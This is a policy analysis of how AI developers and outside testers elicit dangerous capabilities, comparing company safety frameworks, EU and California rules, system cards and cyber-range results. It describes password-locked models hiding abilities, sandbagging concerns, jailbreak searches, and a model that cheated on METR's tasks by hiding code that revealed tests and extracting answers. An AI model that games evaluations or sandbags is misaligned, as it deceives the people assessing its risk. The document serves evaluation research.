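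Scaffolds will plausibly matter less over time. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful work, often on tasks where the model uses tools over many steps. This training brings out abilities that once required a clever scaffold. Coding fits this pattern. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 with only a command line came within about seven percentage points of its best results on SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of software repairs. Developers had put enormous effort into coding, so a scaffold could add little.

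Goemans, Altman and colleagues think the gain depends on the type of scaffold. Basic tools and prompting schemes help less as models become more competent. For example, an instruction to reason step by step adds nothing if the model already does so. Complex systems with many steps and extensive tool access can help more as models improve, because weak models can't use them. A model that can't program, for instance, gets no benefit from a scaffold that lets it write its own library of game solvers.

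The ARC-AGI-3 scores can support either view, depending on the arithmetic:

| Model | Standard | With memory features | Score multiplied by | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 2.9 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | 62.7% | 98.6% | 1.6 | 96% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 1.4 | 100% |

Over these three models, the gain from better memory halved as a multiple of the standard score but more than tripled as a share of the points the model had been missing. Since a score can't go above 100%, the multiple has to fall as the standard score rises, so its fall is weak evidence of whether scaffolds are becoming less useful. The share recovered is more informative for a safety test because it shows how much of an apparent failure the setup caused. But Sol's row comes from OpenAI's own run on the public games, so the trend is only suggestive.

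The evidence suggests that gains are small when the developer has already trained the model heavily on similar work and the test uses a normal agent setup, but could be huge when the task is unfamiliar or the test scaffold lacks something basic. A developer has no commercial reason to improve its model at planning a biological attack. Gains on dangerous tasks may therefore be closer to those on ARC-AGI-3 in July than to those on SWE-bench, except where the tasks overlap with ordinary coding, as much of hacking does.

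### Fine-tuning as elicitation

Unlike a scaffold, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It can work as elicitation because a model's usual behavior doesn't show everything the model has learned. A model may be able to do a task but leave half of it to the user, or stop with most of its token budget unused. Training on a few examples of finishing the task can change that habit without teaching the model anything about the task.

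METR includes fine-tuning for tool use, instruction following and general persistence in its minimum standard for elicitation. It then sorts the remaining failures by how easily a tester could fix them. "Spurious" failures disappear after a little training or a bug fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks. "Real" failures, such as a lack of technical knowledge, have no obvious fix. METR places "tradeoffs" between the two, where a fix for one kind of task may cause trouble on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

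A tester who doesn't have time to repair a spurious failure may count the run as a success. This is a quick way to estimate what a better-trained model would do, but it relies on the tester judging the failure correctly. METR presented its categories as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment. One is already out of date. METR listed difficulty compressing the necessary information on long tasks as a real limitation, but OpenAI's compaction setting now does much of this compression.

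### Which methods recover a hidden ability?

Testers don't know how much of an ordinary model's ability they have missed. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to hide a known ability, performing well only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the performance without the password.

The researchers hid the abilities in two ways. They trained the simpler "password-locked" models to give poor answers unless given the password. For the tougher models, they adapted circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal processing behind unwanted outputs. The tasks were multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction and programming problems.

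The researchers tried few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt; prefilling, which writes the first words of the model's answer for it; and activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. They also fine-tuned the models, either on the tasks or with anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with requests.

| Task and type of model | What recovered the ability |
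|---|---|
| Multiple choice, password-locked | Many methods, including prompting; combinations helped |
| Multiple choice, circuit-broken | Harder, but combined methods still worked quite well |
| Programming, circuit-broken | Only fine-tuning, including anti-refusal training |

Activation steering was ineffective overall. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever the tester is able to do it.

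The difference between the two kinds of task makes sense because a multiple-choice question requires only one correct letter, so a small push may be enough. A working program requires a long series of correct choices, and the hidden training can interfere with any of them. Most of the abilities that worry evaluators, such as carrying out a network attack, look more like the programming problems.

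When a test uses prompting alone, a low score on knowledge questions is therefore better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a low score on long practical tasks. Even the best prompt may not bring out an ability that a modest amount of fine-tuning would. This matters most for outside testers who can only reach a model through its public interface, since the developer may not offer fine-tuning there.

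The experiment is limited because the researchers hid the abilities on purpose. Abilities that an ordinary model fails to show because of a clumsy scaffold should be easier to elicit than those of a circuit-broken model, while those of a capable model that deliberately sandbags might be harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists sandbagging among his worries about GPT-6.2 Astra, although a reviewer's warning is much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

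A password-locked model can also serve as a positive control, and METR suggests using one to check an evaluation procedure.

### Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach it?

A model trained on solutions to dangerous tasks may learn to do them from that training. A high score afterwards would then show what the model could be taught, but would be weak evidence of what it could do before. This objection has some force, because training on correct demonstrations sometimes raised the scores of honest models too in the earlier sandbagging experiments.

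The amount and content of the training data help show whether fine-tuning taught the model something new or drew out knowledge it already had. If fifty examples of completed network exercises raise a model's score on quite different exercises from 10% to 55%, the examples can't have contained most of the knowledge it used. If the improvement requires a lot of specialist material and appears only on questions that material covers, the model probably learned something new.

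A comparison model gives a better check. Suppose researchers give the same fifty examples to a similar model that never had the ability, and its score rises from 10% to 15%. Then about 5 points of the first model's 45-point gain could come from what the examples taught it, and the other 40 more likely reflect ability it already had. This works well with password-locked models because the researchers know what they hid. For a new frontier model, the best available comparison may be an older, weaker model. If that model also learns more slowly, researchers would mistake some of the effect of teaching for hidden ability.

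Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill or bring out one it already had, and how much the difference matters depends on who could do the training. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the model's weights can fine-tune it, so a skill that costs a few hundred dollars to teach is about as dangerous as one that was already there. A customer who can't fine-tune the model can't use either kind of skill unless a better prompt or scaffold can reach it. But if the worry is that the model is hiding something from its developer, a newly taught skill is a false alarm, so the developer needs to find out whether the skill was already there.

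## What do safety frameworks and laws require?

Most company safety frameworks that address elicitation call for testing models with good tools and roughly the resources a real attacker would have. Some also call for testing a model that doesn't refuse. None of their elicitation clauses sets a token budget or a number of attempts. The European Union's code of practice calls for similar testing, although developers may comply with the underlying law in other ways. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework but lets them choose the test configuration.

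### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has the most detailed clause. Testers aim to approximate what the adversary in the threat model could extract, using the model's highest-capability settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". They also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

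The aim and the measures can imply different tests. At the High level for biology, the adversary is a "novice" with a basic technical background, who probably wouldn't have the best scaffold and wouldn't normally have a version of the model without refusals. But OpenAI says the measures approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", so it evidently intends evaluators to elicit generously.

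A tester can follow this clause and still miss a better scaffold that someone publishes a month later. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 95% on ARC-AGI-3 with an outside scaffold, but 38.3% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It says it allows for this uncertainty, but not by how much. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI suggests finding elicitation that overcomes the problem or assuming "a conservative upper bound" on the score the model would get without sandbagging. It gives no method for calculating that bound.

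The configuration matters most in the automated tests, because every covered model must take them. If a model scores below levels that OpenAI chose in advance, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model hasn't reached High and recommend nothing further. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by experts. A weak scaffold could therefore lower the score enough to end the assessment before anyone tries these slower methods.

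OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's code. It repeats the lower-bound principle, but its chapter on risk assessment doesn't mention the highest settings, the low-refusal version or the best scaffolds. OpenAI says this document and its Preparedness Framework together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework also covers cases where the company goes beyond the law. OpenAI's most specific promises about configuration are therefore outside the document it designates as its framework under California law. For the EU, this document is only a public summary, so the full version may contain more.

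In the same chapter, OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. This seems to reverse the usual asymmetry, in which success is stronger evidence than failure, but it makes sense when the task is much easier than the real threat. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory technique probably can't guide a novice through an experiment, but one that answers them all might still be a poor guide. Failure on the easy task still means little unless the tester used good elicitation.

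### Google DeepMind

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, Google DeepMind says it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people will likely build with the model. The corresponding sentence in version 3.0, which METR quotes, mentioned scaffolding and other augmentations but not inference compute.

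Google DeepMind's "likely" is a weaker standard than OpenAI's "could". An expert team could perhaps build an elaborate scaffold for designing pathogens, but if nobody is likely to build one, Google DeepMind's wording doesn't require testing a model with it. However, Google DeepMind's wording also covers systems that don't exist yet, while OpenAI's covers only scaffolds that are available now.

The clause doesn't mention refusals. But Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". That implies testing a low-refusal variant, though the framework doesn't explicitly require one.

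Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level acts as a safety buffer. If fast progress makes the buffer look too small, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. The company doesn't say how big the buffer should be.

### Anthropic's elicitation clause, and its removal

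Until February 2026, Anthropic had one of the strictest clauses. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that its researchers, with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers", could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Testers had to assume that jailbreaks and stolen weights were possible, so they had to test a model without its safety training. They also had to consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

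The word "extrapolate" means testers can use fewer resources than an attacker would if they can estimate what the extra resources would add, for example with a capability curve. Anthropic also had to forecast informally how much results might improve with better elicitation before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make the case that the model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, even if the tests had found no danger.

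The policy required Anthropic to allow for future improvements from methods available to a "moderately resourced group". It did not have to allow for improvements that relied on large amounts of custom infrastructure or on confidential information, such as an intelligence agency's data.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, had included numbers, such as 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger level. If the 1% refers to training compute, a $100 million training run would have come with $1 million of elicitation. That would be four times the cost of the most expensive row of the invented hacking test, where 100 tasks cost at most $250,000.

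In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both numbers with a requirement that testers match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. It said that specific methods may become outdated and that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to set a precise buffer. This is reasonable, since 1% could be wasteful for a multiple-choice test and far too little for a long cyberattack. But the new requirement is harder for outsiders to check than whether Anthropic had spent 1%. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n.

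Anthropic completely rewrote its scaling policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has no elicitation clause. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must include the capability evaluations and their results. The company promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but says it can't give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Readers therefore can't look up the test configuration in the policy beforehand, though they may learn it from a report after the tests.

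Anthropic's new policy still specifies which attackers to consider. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers argue their models won't make individuals and relatively small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For new weapons, the threshold concerns a well-resourced team, such as a program with millions of dollars and help from people with recent PhDs. For automated research, the argument has to cover teams backed by leading states, and even malicious employees. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

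One threshold, Anthropic's for automated AI research, does limit cost. Anthropic will count it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times what those employees cost. A dramatic acceleration of AI progress would also cross the threshold, whatever it cost.

Version 3.4 also sets a goal for testing the deployed configuration. Anthropic plans to improve its internal red team until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined.

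### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, resembles Anthropic's old clause. Testers should extrapolate from the resources they use to those available to the actors in each threat model. They can fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability, or use prompts and scaffolds that bring it out, such as several agents working together. Under this wording, a skill learned through fine-tuning can count as much as one the model already had.

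Amazon says it runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find the "outer bounds" of its models' critical capabilities. If tests can only establish lower bounds, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, these evaluations can't do that. OpenAI's wording is more accurate on this point.

Meta prepares the version it tests to account for the tools and scaffolds "in the current ecosystem" that a particular attacker might use. It may also consider the attacker's costs and access to computing power, restricted materials or laboratories. Meta can therefore assume less than maximum resources where an attacker faces real barriers. This helps avoid false alarms, but it depends heavily on Meta's estimate of what the attacker has access to and can afford.

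xAI has no comparable clause, but it does set a number for the deployed configuration. METR quotes its rule that a system may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A rate of 5% would be just over the limit. At that rate, someone who asked 20 such questions would get at least one answer about 64% of the time if refusals were independent. The limit is easy to check, but it says little about how much a determined person could get by asking repeatedly.

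### How many frameworks address elicitation?

In December 2025, METR found elicitation commitments in seven of twelve company policies, those of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The policies of Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI had none. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. If it had used version 3.4 and the other eleven policies were unchanged, the count would probably be six.

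The research organization SaferAI graded the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One of its 65 criteria is how well a company supports the claim that its elicitation methods are comprehensive enough to match real attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. OpenAI's score is high for this study, in which no company scored more than 34% overall.

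The companies scored lower on accounting for changes after the first test. Anthropic and Microsoft did best on accounting for later improvements such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, with 50%, while seven companies scored 10% or less. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes, such as attackers' growing abilities and the falling cost of elicitation. SaferAI graded what companies had put in writing, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic has since replaced the policy behind its scores.

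### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models a detailed way to comply with it. Appendix 3.2, which METR reproduces, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The techniques must minimise the risk of "under-elicitation" and of "model deception during model evaluations", such as sandbagging. Suitable methods include fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and changing the scaffold, tools, rate limits or "test-time compute" (inference compute).

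These methods are examples, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to use them all. But the required standard is high. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for developers that draws mainly on the Code, quotes the Code's definition of "state-of-the-art" as something that "goes beyond best practice". A developer can't meet that standard just by copying its competitors. Outsiders built a much better scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, and if they did the same for a dangerous task, the developer would presumably have to try their scaffold or something equally good.

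According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation under the same appendix must match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. These requirements can call for different configurations, since a capable misuser may have a custom scaffold and a large budget, while the expected use may be a chat window with filters. A developer that tested only one configuration would have trouble showing that it had met both requirements.

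The European Commission allows less advanced methods where they are enough to rule out a systemic risk "conclusively". This helps developers of weak models, but such methods can hardly be conclusive for a model near a threshold.

The Code also affects who gets which version of the model. In METR's example framework, outside evaluators receive the most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. The framework also has a section on giving evaluators adequate resources.

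CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool. Developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. The Act's duties applied to new models from August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were scheduled to start a year later. These powers include demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls.

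### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It requires large developers to write, publish, and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, and how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. METR's comparison of policies and laws lists no provision in the bill about elicitation.

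The law can still bind a company to a promise about elicitation if the promise is in the company's official framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports a maximum fine of $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises 50 million tokens per attempt and then allows 10 million has clearly broken its promise, but if it promises "appropriate" compute, a regulator would have to argue about what was appropriate. A company can also keep its more detailed commitments in a separate voluntary document. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for California rather than its Preparedness Framework, which has the stricter clause. Anthropic handles the state's requirements in separate compliance documents and calls its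 Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, identifies New York's RAISE Act as another law that builds on company frameworks.

### When must a developer test again?

The frameworks differ in how they deal with better scaffolds and cheaper tokens that arrive after a model's release.

| Framework | What triggers a new assessment | Does a better scaffold for an existing model trigger one? |
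|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A new frontier model, or a significant change such as fine-tuning access, released weights or major features | Only if OpenAI thinks it necessary |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A new frontier model, or a new version whose gains could undermine the earlier case for safety | Not automatically |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | Yes, after six months |
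| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A Risk Report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | The next report covers the model, but the policy doesn't require new tests |
| Microsoft | Six months since the last evaluation, at most | Yes, within six months |
| Amazon | A major update that could meaningfully improve capabilities | Not by itself |

Anthropic's old policy required an immediate full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, meaning an improvement equal to training with four times the computation. Better elicitation could wait six months. Davidson, Denain and colleagues found that most of the scaffolds, tools and other enhancements they reviewed improved models more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. A single enhancement could therefore exceed the training gain that triggered an immediate assessment. Anthropic said it used a fixed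 interval because it had no good way to measure such improvements, and its Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment sooner.

Less than six months after Claude Opus 5 came out, outside groups had reported ARC-AGI-3 scores of around 100% for it, up from about 30% at release. If a dangerous ability had improved as quickly, a developer that tests every six months could have missed the entire rise.

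METR's example framework calls for more frequent testing during development. The developer runs lighter tests after each doubling of effective compute, after each stage of later training, and before giving the model new tools. After release, it repeats the full assessment of its most capable model every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. Affordances include the tools and computing power a model can use, so a developer would struggle to claim this exception once a much better scaffold was in wide use.

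### The clauses side by side

The table compares only what each text requires for elicitation. A dash means that the clause doesn't address the point.

| Text | Refusals | Scaffold and tools | Compute | Attempts | Fine-tuning | Whose resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Negligible | Best now available | Highest settings | – | If releasing weights | The adversary in the threat model |
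| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Removal implied | "Appropriate" | "Appropriate" | – | – | People likely to build on the model |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Removed | What a realistic attacker would have | Enough to extrapolate | – | Basic, at minimum | Realistic attackers |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | – | – | – | – | – | From small teams to leading states, by threat |
| Microsoft | – | Whatever brings out the ability | Extrapolated to the attacker's | – | One option | Actors in each threat model |
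| Amazon | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | – | What the attacker could find | May consider the attacker's access | – | – | A particular attacker |
| EU Code | – | State of the art | Adapted as needed | – | Given as an example | Potential misusers and expected users |
| California | – | – | – | – | – | – |

These clauses leave testers a lot of freedom. In the invented hacking test, the helpful-only variant solved 40, 55, 60 or 75 tasks, depending on the budget and number of attempts, and the threshold was 50. A tester could use Google DeepMind's word "appropriate" to justify any of those four results. OpenAI's "highest-capability" settings probably require the larger budget, which leaves 60 and 75, both above the threshold. The two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and each say it had followed its framework.

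The attempts column is empty, even though counting any success instead of the average success rate can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. The August 2025 version of METR's example framework shows how a developer could specify this. In that version, a model reaches a cyber risk tier when, with good elicitation, it solves challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours "with 50% reliability", at a cost similar to or lower than that of hiring experts. A developer worried about attackers who can retry in private could keep this wording and lower the 50% to 5%.

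## Which configurations do developers and outside testers actually test?

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's dangerous abilities in many configurations, some with far more resources than others. In the browser attack, Astra ran for more than a day and could use up to 64 subagents. In one of the AI-research tests, it had five hours and one graphics processor. Outside testers often get a version with the relevant safeguards removed, but may have only a few days to test it before release.

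### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card that reports how they tested its safety. The table shows the settings OpenAI gives for the main capability tests in Astra's card. A dash means the card's description of the test omits the setting.

| Test | Variant and refusals | Effort, tokens or time | Attempts | Scaffold and tools |
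|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High threshold (four tests) | Model that can refuse; second score counts refusals as correct | – | – | – |
| Biology, Critical threshold (four tests) | Ordinary model, plus a helpful-only variant on three | – | – | Python and specialist tools on some |
| ExploitBench (known browser-engine flaws) | – | Several effort levels | Five, pooled | Source code, patch, debugging tools |
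| ExploitGym (869 known software flaws) | – | Scores plotted against output tokens, up to a cap | – | Source code, no internet |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | – | Tokens added up over attempts | One, and best of four | – |
| Browser and operating-system attacks | – | Ultra effort | – | Codex, web access, up to 64 subagents |
| PostTrainBench Lite (improving a small AI model) | – | Five hours, one graphics processor | – | Internet, stored datasets |
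| MLE-Bench Revised (machine-learning contests) | – | – | Up to three scored submissions | – |

The table has no column for fine-tuning because none of these descriptions mentions training Astra on the dangerous task. But OpenAI says that fine-tuning, longer runs and other scaffolds might have raised the scores.

The cyber rows omit the model variant, which matters because safeguards can greatly change the results. In a separate test, OpenAI found that Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under its standard safeguards, but 92% with Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted security professionals. The model that scored 100% on ExploitBench was therefore almost certainly less restricted than the public one. It is unclear from the description whether OpenAI used a helpful-only variant or the ordinary model with its outer filters off.

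### Where a better setup could have changed the verdict

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, its highest level, so better elicitation could not have raised that rating. Better elicitation could have changed OpenAI's conclusions that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, because a weak test setup could miss capabilities above those thresholds.

The AI-research tests include some of the tightest limits in the card. In PostTrainBench Lite, the model must turn a small, partly trained AI model into a more useful one. OpenAI cut the full benchmark's time limit from ten hours to five. The shorter limit is fine for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that Astra couldn't do the work.

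MLE-Bench Revised is a stranger case because OpenAI had a more powerful setup but reported the score from a weaker one. OpenAI first used a scaffold that uses extra inference compute to produce a set of strong solutions, then scored solutions made without that scaffold by how they ranked against the strong ones. This is a sensible way to stop a benchmark from maxing out, but the strong solutions would be more useful for estimating an upper bound on what the model can do.

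The biology results leave more room for error. On a test of predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, the helpful-only variant scored 0.45 and the ordinary model 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75, so refusals clearly weren't the main obstacle. Astra came closest to a threshold when predicting how well altered versions of a virus's protein shell would package. It scored 0.528 against 0.600, using Python, web search and 5,000 labeled examples. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and bases them partly on a survey of experts, so a gap of 0.07 isn't very reassuring.

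Even in the browser attack, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas, point it to promising parts of the code or steer it away from dead ends. According to OpenAI, a person provides this kind of guidance in most vulnerability research with AI agents. The test was generous as a measure of what Astra can do alone, but a skilled criminal would add their own expertise, so the configuration fell short of the maximum for that threat model.

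### Tests with the safeguards on

OpenAI tests the deployed configuration separately, by trying to break it. Part of this work on Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about eight days on a thousand GPUs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. The Astra figure covers only part of the work, so the lower number doesn't show that OpenAI reduced its effort.

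These searches sometimes use a capability benchmark. OpenAI can run a model jailbroken for cyber requests on ExploitBench to check whether it can still write exploits, since a jailbreak that gets past refusals may also make the model less competent. No previously reported cyber jailbreak led to a qualifying exploit on Astra. Comparing that result with the 100% from the capability test shows the gap between what the model can do and what an attacker could get from it with a known jailbreak. OpenAI also found new jailbreaks that did elicit help with exploits, and it added protections against them before release.

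In biology, SecureBio sent harmful and harmless requests to a safeguarded version of Astra. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. It gave some kind of answer to the other harmful requests, about one in six, but SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that such answers vary a lot in risk.

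OpenAI has also tried to measure ordinary use before a release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. It then estimated how often the new replies would break its rules. For harassment, the estimate was about 8.6 times per 100,000 turns. This method partly answers Kaur's complaint that test prompts don't resemble real questions. But it measures what the model tends to do rather than what it can do, and it tests the model without its outer filters. Such a sample would also include very few determined attackers, because they are rare.

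### When the card and the model don't match

Critics objected that OpenAI's system card for o1, a 2024 reasoning model, described a different version from the one OpenAI released. Such a mismatch can matter, since SecureBio's DNA-screening test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that two safeguarded versions of one model can differ greatly in what they refuse.

Smaller mistakes are common. Two days after publishing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had been labeled Mythos instead of Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one business simulation, from "max" to "high". OpenAI revised Astra's scores on its health benchmarks 19 days after release because it had run them with the wrong settings. None of these corrections concerned a dangerous capability, and the companies deserve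 credit for publishing them, but they show how easily a developer can lose track of which configuration produced a number.

In its later card for version 5.1, Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released. If Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to an older model, as Fable 5 did, this can be true only of the underlying model, not of what the public gets. The more detailed comparison in the same passage, with Claude Opus 5, covers only Mythos 5.1.

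A test can also use the right model but leave out basic techniques. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had run evaluations without best-of-n sampling, which picks the best of several answers, or chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. Neither needs special engineering, and leaving out best-of-n sampling could easily have put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

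### Versions that nobody tested

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a 2025 survey by a former OpenAI employee, recommends that companies train a special version of each model for a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, and see how far it can get. The survey found that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that its public reports did not make clear whether it had followed through. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework narrows the commitment, calling for fine-tuning only when the company plans to release the weights.

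One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because other people will later build better scaffolds for it. The author agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. That reply is hard to answer, because a company can fairly be blamed for not testing a model it already has, even if it can't be blamed for not testing a scaffold that doesn't exist yet.

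When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it did not rerun its safety evaluations on the Pro mode, which uses extra compute for parallel attempts. It reasoned that the results for the ordinary thinking mode were a strong proxy. Later figures give this some support, since using four agents instead of one raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on SEC-Bench Pro and TerminalBench by only about three points. But three points are enough to matter for a model just below a threshold, and a proxy that works for coding might not work for a task where the ordinary mode usually fails and an attacker needs only one success.

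OpenAI has since tested at least one such mode directly, using Ultra effort for the browser and operating-system attacks with Astra. The descriptions of Astra's biology tests don't mention parallel agents.

### What outside testers get

Outsiders can test only the versions that a developer gives them, unless the model is already public. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final model, a "railfree" version (OpenAI's term for helpful-only), access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold, and answers to a questionnaire. This is much more than a customer gets, but the list doesn't include fine-tuning.

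The railfree version partly makes up for testers being unable to train the model themselves. Anti-refusal training brought out hidden programming ability in experiments by Hofstätter and colleagues, and a tester with a railfree model gets a similar benefit without doing the training. But METR still couldn't have trained Sol to use a particular hacking tool, or to keep going when it would normally give up.

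| Tester | Model | Version it tested | A limit on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and helpful-only | OpenAI had to approve the published summary |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release and helpful-only, filters off; two versions with safeguards | Fixed time and compute on a protein-design task |
| Four private red teams | GPT-6 Astra | With safeguards, plus feedback on which layer blocked a request | Tested the safeguards, not the full ability |
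| AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Pre-release, cyber safeguards off | Four days of testing |
| AISI and its US counterpart | Kimi K3 | Downloadable weights | Ten attempts at the simulated network |

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. Readers therefore partly depend on the company whose model was tested to learn about an outside test like this, though that doesn't mean the results are wrong.

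METR's main difficulty with Sol was cheating, which better access would not have solved. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold, a simple loop of thought, action and observation. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how it counted the runs in which Sol cheated. METR also suspects that the wording of a scaffold's prompts affects how often models cheat, which would make that wording another part of the configuration.

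Differences in setup may also explain why OpenAI and Irregular, an outside tester, reached different findings about Astra. Irregular ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's staff achieved two, one against a browser and one against an operating system's core.

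Irregular's tests ran without public internet access, while OpenAI's had web access and dozens of subagents. The targets also differed, and the two organizations may not mean the same thing by "hardened", so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the setup alone. But anyone who had seen only Irregular's results would have had good reason to doubt that Astra was Critical.

### Zero Energy

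AISI's test of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra came closer to OpenAI's view. The test used AISI's Zero Energy range, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model started on an ordinary hacker's workstation with no login for the company's systems. Its only goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator, and AISI gave it no further instructions.

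| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

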